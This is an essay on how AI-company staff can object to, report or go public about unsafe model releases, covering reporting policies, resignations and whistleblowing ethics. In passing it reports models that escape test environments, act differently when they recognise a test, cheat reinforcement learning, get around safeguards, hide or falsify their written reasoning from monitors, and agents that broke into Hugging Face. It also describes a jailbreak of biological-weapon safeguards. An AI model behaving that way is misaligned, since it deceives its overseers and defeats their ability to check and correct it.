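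A bridge engineer's licence reinforces her safety duties. She puts her seal on the drawings, and she can lose her licence for sealing an unsafe design. If she refuses, her employer has to find another licensed engineer willing to take the same risk. If an AI engineer refuses, the employer can give the work to anyone, licensed or not. The United States had a licensing exam for software engineers, but the council that ran it dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but engineers don't need to be members to train models.

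Engineers have no general legal right to refuse to ship a system they judge unsafe. American workplace-safety rules protect some workers who refuse a task that could kill or seriously injure them, but an engineer who refuses to ship a system is usually worried about harm to the public. Whistleblowing laws protect some people who report a danger, but they don't give them a right to refuse to work on it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a tester's signature before a release.

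Licensing AI engineers wouldn't solve this problem quickly. A structural engineer can refuse to seal a beam design because her profession agrees on how much load the beam must carry. AI engineers haven't agreed on how often a model can be allowed to try to escape a test environment, so a licensing board would struggle to decide who had been negligent.

Objecting can also put an engineer's pay or visa at risk. Much of a researcher's pay at AI companies comes as shares that typically vest, or become the employee's property, over about four years. Someone with a grant worth $4 million who leaves after 18 months gives up $2.5 million. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, people who later criticised the company could once lose even the equity they had already earned, though Newsday reported in 2024 that OpenAI had released former staff from those agreements. A foreign engineer on an H-1B, a common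 US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or make other arrangements.

Engineers may also worry about their reputations. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, told the New York Times that people in the field had long been afraid of seeming too alarmist. A famous researcher whose shares have vested risks much less by objecting than a junior evaluator on a visa, who may have seen the worrying test result first.

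### Putting the objection in writing

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes them put off leaving and try voice first. Managers are more likely to listen if they think the person might otherwise go, so someone who would never leave has a weaker voice.

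The mildest form of voice is a written objection. Boisjoly sent one to Lund in a memo the summer before the Challenger disaster. The memo didn't prevent the launch, but it made it hard for Lund to claim later that he hadn't been told.

Objections tend to be weakened or lost as they are passed up to senior managers. At five on the morning of the launch, Lucas asked what had happened with the concern raised the previous evening. He heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather, but that everyone now agreed there was no problem. The four most senior officials whom the commission's chairman asked about Thiokol's objections had not heard of them. An engineer who objects should therefore ask that her objection reach the decision-maker in her own words, and that the decision-maker respond to it.

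She should also say what would change her mind. The evaluator in the invented case could write that the model tried to reach the internet in 3 of 40 runs, that nobody knows why, and that she wants two weeks to find out. She could offer to withdraw her objection if the team found and fixed the cause and 100 further runs produced no attempt. A hundred clean runs would put the true rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. That would not be conclusive. *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) cites researchers who believe that models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour. But her offer gives her managers something specific to do, and they have to explain themselves if they go ahead without doing it. Boisjoly had no such conditions to offer when NASA asked him for numbers, and Mulloy could treat the missing data as a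 point against him.

Some objections at AI companies have had results. OpenAI's preparedness team got a fallback model by complaining about the GPT-4o timetable. The company overruled some of its testers in 2025, but their objections led to a rule that lets impressions like theirs block a release.

A safety researcher who opposes every launch may find that her objections are easily discounted. Hirschman noticed that officials who doubted the Vietnam War could become the government's licensed dissenters. Their colleagues knew in advance what they would say, and could feel that the other side had been heard. The researcher is less likely to end up in this position if she has sometimes told managers that a model was fine.

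### Refusing a task

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later said he had refused to sign the recommendation to launch. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that Kilminster signed all such documents. Either way, Kilminster's signature was enough. McDonald kept arguing after the call, adding that there was ice on the launch pad and that rough seas were driving the recovery ships towards shore. NASA's managers told him the decision wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

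Refusing achieves most when the company can't easily replace the person, such as the only engineer responsible for a safeguard. It is also easier to justify when the task is narrow. An evaluator who won't write "no significant anomalies" because it is false is only doing her job. California's SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a sensible manager would not insist. An engineer who won't do any work on a release is demanding much more, because he is asking the company to reorganise the work around his judgement.

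An engineer asked to ship a system they judge unsafe should refuse openly. If they quietly do bad work instead, like the Milgram participants who secretly gave weaker shocks, their managers will have false information about the system, which could make it more dangerous.

### The company's side

Companies have good reasons not to let everyone refuse. An engineer may lack information that her managers have. At Thiokol, Mason knew of tests in which O-rings still sealed after the company had cut pieces an eighth of an inch deep out of them, about three times the depth of the worst erosion on any flight. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that his level of management resolved many problems without telling anyone above it. If every worried engineer had been able to stop a launch, the shuttle might never have flown. In the earlier example of 20 testers, individual vetoes could stop a safe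 model more often than not, even if each tester rarely raised a false alarm.

But Mason's tests showed only that a damaged seal could hold, while Boisjoly was worried that a cold seal wouldn't move into place in time. Managers who do have a wider view should be able to explain how it addresses an engineer's specific objection.

A company could also give testers a power weaker than a veto. Suppose any of the 20 could hold a release for three days, and an executive could end the hold early only by answering the concern in writing. If the company dealt with all the concerns at the same time, false alarms would delay each release by an average of about two days. That seems a short delay for a model that took months to build, although it might feel much longer if a rival launched in the meantime.

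A formal veto doesn't guarantee much by itself. Thiokol had one before the Challenger launch, because NASA's George Hardy had said he wouldn't launch against its recommendation. NASA's managers therefore argued with Thiokol, which depended on NASA for business. If an AI company gave a single evaluator the power to stop a release, everyone who wanted the release would put pressure on her, so she would need a job that didn't depend on them.

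### Acting together

A large group of employees is harder for a company to ignore or replace than a single engineer. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within a week. The staff had overruled the board that was supposed to check the chief executive, so collective pressure doesn't always help the people who want more oversight.

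The biggest staff letter of 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", published in July, asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* reported more than 1,100 signatories. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and, according to Fortune, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

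Executives could easily sign the letter because it didn't ask their companies to stop doing anything. This made it more impressive to politicians but less useful for pressuring employers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the signatures with LinkedIn staff numbers and estimated that about 4% of employees at the companies he counted had signed, with 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory. He thought the share was much higher among the best-known researchers. The others may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never seen the letter.

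The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants to create stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September 2026 and urged people who stayed in their jobs to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". There is no public record yet of a company changing a decision because of the coalition.

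A group of engineers would probably have the most influence if they agreed beforehand on what they would do in a particular case. For example, the people who run a company's dangerous-capability tests could announce that they won't sign off on any evaluation done in less than two weeks. The company couldn't easily replace all of them before a launch, and each would risk less than if she refused alone.

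### Resigning

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Newsday noted that the company formed a new safety committee soon after he and others left, but it may have had other reasons, since it was about to begin developing its next generation of models.

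Two more researchers left in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he didn't specify why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Two days later Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and published an essay in the New York Times about its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Neither departure is known to have changed a company's decision, but Hitzig gave readers and regulators a specific plan to examine, whereas Anthropic could have agreed with all of Sharma's letter without changing anything.

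Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had much more visible effects. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and a former colleague said he had taken the group chat public. The Irish Times describes staff at several companies urging executives to pause, and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind speaking openly about their fears. One of them, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, did so without resigning, putting the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

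That same week, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress. Coxon may have hastened both statements, but concern had been growing since the Hugging Face attack in July, and Amodei may already have been writing his essay. President Trump called the talk of a slowdown a "hoax", and The New Voice of Ukraine reports that both companies kept developing more powerful systems. Coxon's clearest effect was to make it easier for his colleagues to speak, but no one has shown that he changed how a company trained or released a model.

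Hirschman thought that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave an organisation, which then loses the people most likely to complain. That loss is serious in a safety team. He also pointed out that leaving doesn't always let people escape the harm. A researcher who quits an AI company can still be harmed by its models, so her resignation helps mainly through what it leads other people to do.

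### When the model stays inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be made safe for release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, but some thought that certain models should never be released, and some wanted to stop training new models altogether.

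The sources gave two main technical reasons. The first is that more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat during reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning models write out before they act, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

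Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff feared the executives would put profits first. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

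The report is hard to assess from outside because its sources are anonymous, "many" could mean thirty people or several hundred, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. But the companies did not dispute in their replies that the concern exists. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* records that, in response, Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from these employees, and Senator Brian Schatz thought it indefensible to delay action until the following year.

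An engineer who objects to a launch should say whether she also objects to her colleagues using the model, and under what conditions. One compromise under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies, which would satisfy an engineer who only wanted to prevent a release. But Anthropic's spokesperson has said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had never been released.

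### "If I leave, someone less careful will do it"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who badly needs a job. An older colleague can get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the work will go on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

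If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because development of the weapons will then go more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and he called the issue a matter of integrity. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do. If George has to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make this useful, they can hardly be his own.

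A critic can reply that the lives the weapons might take matter more than George's integrity. Williams didn't think integrity settled every case either. In another of his examples, a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one, and Williams conceded that the traveller should probably do it. The argument about replacement therefore deserves its own answer, including whether it is true.

The case for staying is stronger for a safety evaluator than for George, because she does good by working well, while he can only do good in the laboratory by working slowly. The case is weaker for an engineer whose job is to make the model more capable, because his private worries may make no difference to what he builds.

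Suppose the evaluator would find 60% of a model's serious faults, and her replacement would find 50%. If managers fix one in five reported faults, the company will fix 12% of the serious faults with her and 10% without her. If managers fix four in five, the figures are 48% and 40%. Her carefulness therefore makes four times as much difference when managers fix most reported faults, and it makes none if they never fix any. She can judge how her own managers respond by looking at what happened to the last ten problems she reported.

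Even if the argument is correct about the consequences, she is still responsible for what she does while she stays. Being replaceable wouldn't excuse her for signing a false safety report. A respected safety researcher also helps a company recruit and reassures regulators, and that reassurance may be harder to replace than her test results. If the company ignores those results, she could be making it look safer than it is.

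People who stay in a job to have influence can keep putting off using it. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy under Kennedy and Johnson, called this the "effectiveness trap" in 1968. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War kept quiet to save their influence for a more important issue, then kept quiet again when one came up. An engineer can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave and telling a friend outside the company. For example, she might decide to leave if a second release goes ahead while a serious test result remains unexplained.

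An engineer may stay because she thinks her replacement would be worse, and her company may continue because it thinks its competitors would be worse. According to Fortune, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly. Both claims could be true, and thousands of worried people could still end up building something that most of them would prefer nobody built. The best reason for staff at different companies to act together is that no single resignation fixes this problem.

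But an engineer who resigns may be able to continue the work at another company. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI and continued similar research there. An engineer who can do that gives up much less by resigning than George would by turning down the only job he could find.

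## How do internal reporting channels work, and do they settle concerns?

An engineer who can't persuade her managers but doesn't want to resign may be able to use an internal reporting channel, which lets her raise a concern within the company but outside her usual line of management. The channel might be an anonymous website, a compliance officer or a member of the board. These channels work best when someone has broken a rule, and help much less when everyone has followed the rules but the engineer still thinks the model is dangerous.

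OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reporting policies, so we can follow one invented report through each. A company's safety framework requires a five-day test of whether a new model can break into computer networks. An evaluator discovers that her team lead let staff start using the model without the test. He tells her the previous version passed and the new one is nearly identical. She isn't sure he is right, and she can't find any sign that he told anyone else the test was skipped.

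### The skipped test at OpenAI

The evaluator first has to work out what kind of report she is making. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a report is about either misconduct or an "AI Safety Concern", and the company handles the two differently.

A skipped test could be a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The team lead skipped the test on purpose, though he may have believed that the framework allowed this for a small update. Breaking a law is misconduct even if unintentional, so it could also matter whether OpenAI had promised to run the test under California's SB 53.

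If OpenAI treats the report as an allegation of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to find out whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with colleagues, such as HR staff, and agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". The evaluator should get an update within 30 days.

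If OpenAI treats the report as a safety concern, the Compliance team reviews it with experts on the subject. They check whether "the right decision makers" are making or have made the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is so, or take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance will tell the evaluator when the review is over, but the policy mentions deadlines only under misconduct.

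Neither process is certain to give her what she wants. The misconduct investigation is about the team lead, so it could end with a warning for him while the model remains untested. A safety review of the decision could get the test run without revealing whether he often skips tests. She would do best to report both problems and explicitly ask for someone to run the test.

OpenAI also prohibits retaliation against people who refuse to take part in misconduct. If the team lead told her to record the test as complete, she could refuse and point to this rule. The rule would help an engineer less if she refused to release a model that had passed every required test, because nobody would have committed misconduct.

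### "The right decision makers"

The safety review checks whether the right people made an informed decision about the model, rather than whether the model is safe. The executive in an earlier invented case made the same substitution. OpenAI openly asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

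People can debate a decision sincerely and still get it badly wrong. Thiokol's four executives were entitled to decide whether to recommend launching Challenger, and they listened to their engineers that evening before they voted.

OpenAI could defend its approach by arguing that compliance officers usually aren't qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous, so letting them overrule the SAG would move the decision to people who know less about it. It could also point out that a formal investigation treats someone as a suspect, and that researchers might argue less freely if a colleague who lost the argument could have them investigated for a judgement call.

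Asking who knew what can also catch a common failure. In the first invented case, a compliance officer who knew nothing about AI could have seen the problem by comparing the evaluator's report with the manager's "minor network anomalies." The officer could also catch the skipped test this way if the SAG believes the team ran it.

The defence is weaker when evidence is missing and everyone knows it. Suppose the team lead told the SAG and the chief executive that he had skipped the test, and they let staff use the model anyway. They would have made that decision without knowing what the test would have shown. OpenAI doesn't define "sufficient information", so Compliance could reasonably close the case or escalate it. The experts Compliance consults might also be the people who advised on the original decision.

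OpenAI could improve the review by consulting at least one expert who had no part in the decision, and by telling the evaluator which question the review had answered. A reply might read, "The SAG knew the test was missing. We did not assess whether the model is safe." The evaluator would then know that her original question was still open.

### The same report at Anthropic

Anthropic published its own reporting policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI company insiders, assessed the policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) and found that it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic said it dealt with other misconduct under policies it had not published. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a role then held by co-founder Jared Kaplan, and staff could submit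 them anonymously through an outside company's software. Complaints about the RSO went to Anthropic's president.

Anthropic introduced a revised policy internally in February 2026 and posted it in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option would suit the evaluator, who doesn't yet know whether the team lead had a good reason.

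Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, from July 2026, requires that staff be able to raise concerns with at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). An employee therefore doesn't have to go to the RSO, who may have approved the use of the model in question. Anthropic also promises to investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report is substantiated, and document its findings.

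Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. The board member who receives complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer need not be independent of management, since Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director and the chief executive's sister.

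The investigation would depend on whether the framework required the test for this model. The RSO interprets the framework and so may end up deciding whether there was anything to report, even if the evaluator reports to someone else.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: safety concern | Anthropic: noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide with enough information? | Did someone breach the RSP? |
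| **Who receives or handles it** | Typically Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject experts | The RSO or another recipient the employee chooses |
| **Investigation** | Yes | A review, but no formal investigation | Yes |
| **When the board hears** | Its audit committee may, if the allegation is serious | The SSC may, if Compliance escalates | Every quarter, and promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk |
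| **Timing** | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days | No deadline given | "Promptly" |

### When the rule itself is too weak

Now suppose the team ran the full five-day test, but the evaluator thinks five days is far too short to show what the model can do. Nobody has breached the RSP, so her concern falls outside Anthropic's noncompliance process. At OpenAI she could report it as a safety concern, because the company's examples include gaps in testing and insufficient safeguards. OpenAI's channel therefore covers a wider range of safety concerns, but Anthropic promises to do more about the ones its process covers.

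Anthropic's channel also covers less when the company loosens its framework. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, so continuing without adequate safeguards is no longer automatically a breach. The framework now relies partly on published safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". If the company misses one, it has to discuss this in its next Risk Report, but an employee couldn't report the failure itself as noncompliance.

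At Anthropic, the evaluator could also put her criticism in the internal feedback on the next Risk Report, which the board will see. But that report may be months away, and Anthropic doesn't promise to answer each criticism. Since the board approves changes to the framework, it would make sense to regularly send it a list of the rules that staff consider too weak, with a written reply to each.

### Scoring the policies

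The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, scores companies' whistleblowing policies as part of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The assessment has 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protection for the people who use them, investigations, oversight of the reporting system, and provisions specific to AI. Most of the items come from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The institute gives each item 0 to 10 points, with 0 where it found no information.

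| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not included | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The scores partly measure how much companies disclose. Google came first in November 2025 even though, as Future of Life Institute noted in the same edition, it had no public whistleblowing policy. It earned many of its points by answering the institute's survey. A score of zero means the institute found nothing to assess, so DeepSeek may have a channel that outsiders can't see.

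Meta's score more than doubled in 2026, when it answered the survey. But the Future of Life Institute also reports that Meta was still developing its protocols for reporting AI risks. Under these protocols, the eventual recipients of all reports would include the Chief AI Officer, so employees' concerns about the company's models would reach the executive in charge of them.

Some of the scores are also hard to defend. In 2026 the institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 on whether investigators can communicate with anonymous reporters, after the Future of Life Institute had given it 10 in 2025. OpenAI explicitly offers this in its current policy. The overall score appears to be the average of five group averages, and the group on channels has eight items. Restoring the 10 points would therefore add 10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5 = 0.25, taking OpenAI from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google. The differences between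 the top three companies are too small to mean much.

The items on which every company scored zero are more informative. In both editions, no company got points for measuring how well its reporting system works, having an outsider certify it, or watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation. Some may do these things privately, but they could have said so in the survey.

### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative wants changed

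The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supported the institute's research on these policies, so the two organisations' criticisms are not fully independent. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. The policy grew from three pages to 13 and now gives the central role to the Compliance team. The previous version relied heavily on the legal team, whose job is to protect the company. AIWI had made 13 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of them.

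Its remaining criticisms are mostly about independence. OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, HR and executives. It describes no separate process for complaints about senior leaders, and no appeal for someone who disagrees with the outcome. The lack of an appeal is especially serious for safety concerns, because Compliance decides whether to send them to the board's committee. If the evaluator thinks Compliance has misunderstood her, the policy gives her no direct way to tell the committee.

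AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce the promise not to retaliate, beyond whatever protection the law already gives them. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", which means the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and an internal policy doesn't necessarily change that. AIWI therefore advises people to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern, even internally.

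Retaliation can also be hard to recognise. OpenAI's definition includes subtle forms, such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without such an exception, a poor performer could avoid criticism by filing a report. But a bad review two months after a report could be honest or vindictive, and even the reviewer may not be sure which. A company could have someone outside the team compare an employee's reviews from before and after they reported a concern.

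### Why people don't use the channel

Employees keep quiet about problems in most kinds of organisation. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship, and some thought speaking up would achieve nothing.

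James Detert and Amy Edmondson found in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) that people also hold unspoken rules about speaking up, often without having had a bad experience with their current boss. They believe they need solid data or a solution first, and that they shouldn't go over their boss's head. Using a reporting channel means going over a boss's head, so publishing a policy may not be enough to get people to use the channel. The belief that they need solid data is a particular problem at AI companies, where early warnings can be as vague as a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off.

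The evidence from AI companies themselves is thinner. *AI Companies*, AIWI's campaign page on whistleblowing policies, reports that many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed didn't know about their company's system or didn't understand it. Some suspected it was a trap. One insider who answered AIWI's survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another said that managers automatically found out when an employee took the whistleblowing training. The page doesn't give the number of interviews, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so we can't tell how common these views are.

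Anonymous reporting offers less protection than it seems to when few people know about the problem. If only four people know that a team skipped a test on a model, the team lead can probably guess who reported it. A company-wide problem is safer to report anonymously than one inside a single team. An evaluator who knows about the skipped test could reduce the risk of being identified by waiting until more people know, but staff would keep using an untested model in the meantime.

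Some whistleblowing lawyers advise against using internal channels. They point to a figure, which AIWI cites, that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had reported internally first. But most people do report internally first, so they would make up most of the retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than reporting externally. About 75% of the people who earned SEC awards for their tips had tried internal channels first. The gap between the two figures suggests that internal reporting may carry extra risk, though they describe different groups. Some extra risk is likely, because an employer can't easily retaliate against a whistleblower it doesn't know about.

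### Do internal reports prevent anything?

The best-known evidence comes from a 2020 study by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. According to AIWI, companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

Companies with more complaints may have had less trouble because all large companies have problems, and managers can fix them before anyone sues if staff report them early. But good managers could also encourage people to speak up and independently keep the company out of court, in which case the number of reports would be a sign of a healthy company, not the cause. Either way, directors shouldn't be reassured to hear that nobody has used the channel all year.

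A survey by EQS supports the same conclusion, though EQS sells reporting systems and so has an interest in the result. According to AIWI, a third of the surveyed companies that had lost money through misconduct said they had uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their reporting channels.

These findings may not carry over to concerns about frontier models. An investigator can usually establish whether someone falsified an invoice, but often not whether a model is dangerous, and a fine or lawsuit may come only after the harm. The evidence is therefore more relevant to a complaint that a test was skipped than to a complaint that five days of testing is too short.

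### How to tell whether a channel works

AIWI asks companies to publish their internal reporting policies and evidence of how the systems perform in practice, such as how many reports were made, what happened to them, and how many of the people who made them later left the company. OpenAI has published its policy, and Anthropic has published only the part about its safety framework. No AI company regularly publishes evidence of how its system performs. Publishing such data is fairly normal elsewhere. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

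The campaign began in July 2025 and has more than 35 signatories. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that an AI company he wouldn't name had responded by sending the organisation a cease-and-desist letter.

Anthropic is the closest to publishing results. It once informally shared some information about how staff had used its channel, in a review of its framework with METR, and AIWI credits it as the first frontier company to commit publicly to monitoring its system. Its board already receives quarterly updates, so somebody is presumably counting the reports, and publishing a yearly total would take little work. If the totals are small enough to identify someone, the company could combine several years.

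Outsiders couldn't learn much from the number of concerns raised and closed alone. Suppose OpenAI announced that staff had raised 30 safety concerns in a year, and that Compliance had closed 29 of them after finding that the right people had made an informed decision. That could mean OpenAI makes decisions well or that Compliance almost never finds fault. To find out which, an outside reviewer could read a random sample of the closed cases and judge whether the decision-makers had the information they needed. The company could also publish how many reports led it to run another test, delay a release or change a safeguard.

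Staff surveys would help show whether people trust the channel. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff in a healthy company should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That threshold is a reasonable start, but the remaining 30% could include most of the people who test models. A company should report the result separately for its safety staff, if there are enough of them to keep the answers anonymous.

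The board could also test the channel by having someone report an invented but realistic problem, such as a skipped test, without telling the people who handle reports that it isn't real. The directors would learn how long the report took to reach a person who could stop the model's use, and whether anyone tried to identify the sender.

Real incidents offer an even better test. There is no public record of whether anyone used OpenAI's channel to report the unauthorised traffic that engineers noticed in the Hugging Face case, or of how Compliance responded to any report. After every serious incident, a company could publish whether any employee had raised a related concern beforehand, who received it and how they responded. This would reveal warnings that the channel missed as well as those it handled, and a company couldn't improve its results by discouraging people from reporting.

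## When is it right to take a concern outside the company, and what does the law protect?

An employee who has tried every internal channel may still believe her company is about to do something dangerous. She becomes a whistleblower if she tells a regulator, a journalist or someone else outside the company who could act on it. Philosophers disagree about when she may do this and when she must, and the law doesn't closely follow any of their views.

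Many cases in this literature involve a company that has plainly done wrong and an employee with documents to show it. An AI evaluator's situation is likely to be less clear. Suppose she tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company has run every test its safety framework requires, and the safeguards blocked nearly all of her dangerous requests. But she got past them twice with an unusual kind of prompt. Engineers have blocked that prompt, but she suspects similar ones would still work. She estimates a 1 in 200 chance that someone will use the model to start an outbreak that kills 10,000 people.

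She can't prove this, and colleagues she respects think the real figure is much lower. The company's leaders have read her objection and will release the model next week, which is legal as far as she knows.

### De George: preventing harm

The philosopher Richard De George worked out the standard theory in the early 1980s, partly in response to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought an employee may go public if she meets three conditions:

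1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has told her immediate superior about the danger and explained her moral concern.
3. If her superior did nothing effective, she has tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

She has a duty to go public only if she meets two more:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
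5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

The evaluator has trouble meeting the first condition because she thinks the model probably won't cause an outbreak. Read literally, the condition would rule out warning about any unlikely disaster, however large. It makes more sense to include serious risks, and a 1-in-200 chance of 10,000 deaths is 50 expected deaths. She has met the second condition. To meet the third, she would still have to reach the board, but a reply after the release wouldn't help her, so it seems fair to excuse her from any step that would take longer than a week.

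She clearly fails the fourth condition and probably the fifth. On De George's theory, then, she may go public but doesn't have to.

That seems humane, since few people would blame her for not wrecking her career over a 1-in-200 chance. But the fourth condition is awkward at an AI company, because the company decides how long its evaluators can spend on a model. If it tests very little, they have very little evidence and therefore no duty to warn anyone. Similarly, under the fifth condition, the more harshly a company treats whistleblowers, the weaker their duty to expose it.

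### Davis: avoiding complicity

*Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (Davis, 1996) argues that too many real cases contradict the standard theory for them to be treated as exceptions. Whistleblowers often suffer terribly, which is odd if they have only an ordinary duty to prevent harm when doing so takes a reasonable sacrifice. Some expose deception or other wrongs that don't injure anybody. Whistleblowers also often fail to prevent the harm. Many people consider Boisjoly, the engineer who had opposed the Challenger launch, a model whistleblower, but he testified after the disaster had killed seven people.

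Davis thought the point of whistleblowing is to avoid taking part in a wrong. On his account, an employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work, she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks out. This duty also requires that she be justified in believing that the organisation is doing wrong and that she is contributing to it, and that both beliefs be true.

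Defenders of the standard theory think Davis misread his examples. Boisjoly couldn't save Challenger's crew, but he could help stop NASA from flying another crew with the same seals. This reply works well for Boisjoly's case, but less well for someone who exposes a wrong that is over and won't recur.

The evaluator's work contributes to the release because the company relies on her test results. It is much harder to say whether the release is a serious wrong. If exposing the public to this risk without telling them is wrong, it is wrong even if no outbreak ever happens, so she doesn't have to wait for a disaster to learn whether she was right. But her colleagues considered her evidence and sincerely disagreed. With only two successful prompts as evidence, she is probably not justified in accusing them of serious wrongdoing.

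Her position would change if the company announced that its evaluators had found no way past the safeguards. She would know this was false, and the company would be using her work to deceive people. She would then have a duty to speak under Davis's theory, but under De George's she would still have to ask whether speaking would do any good.

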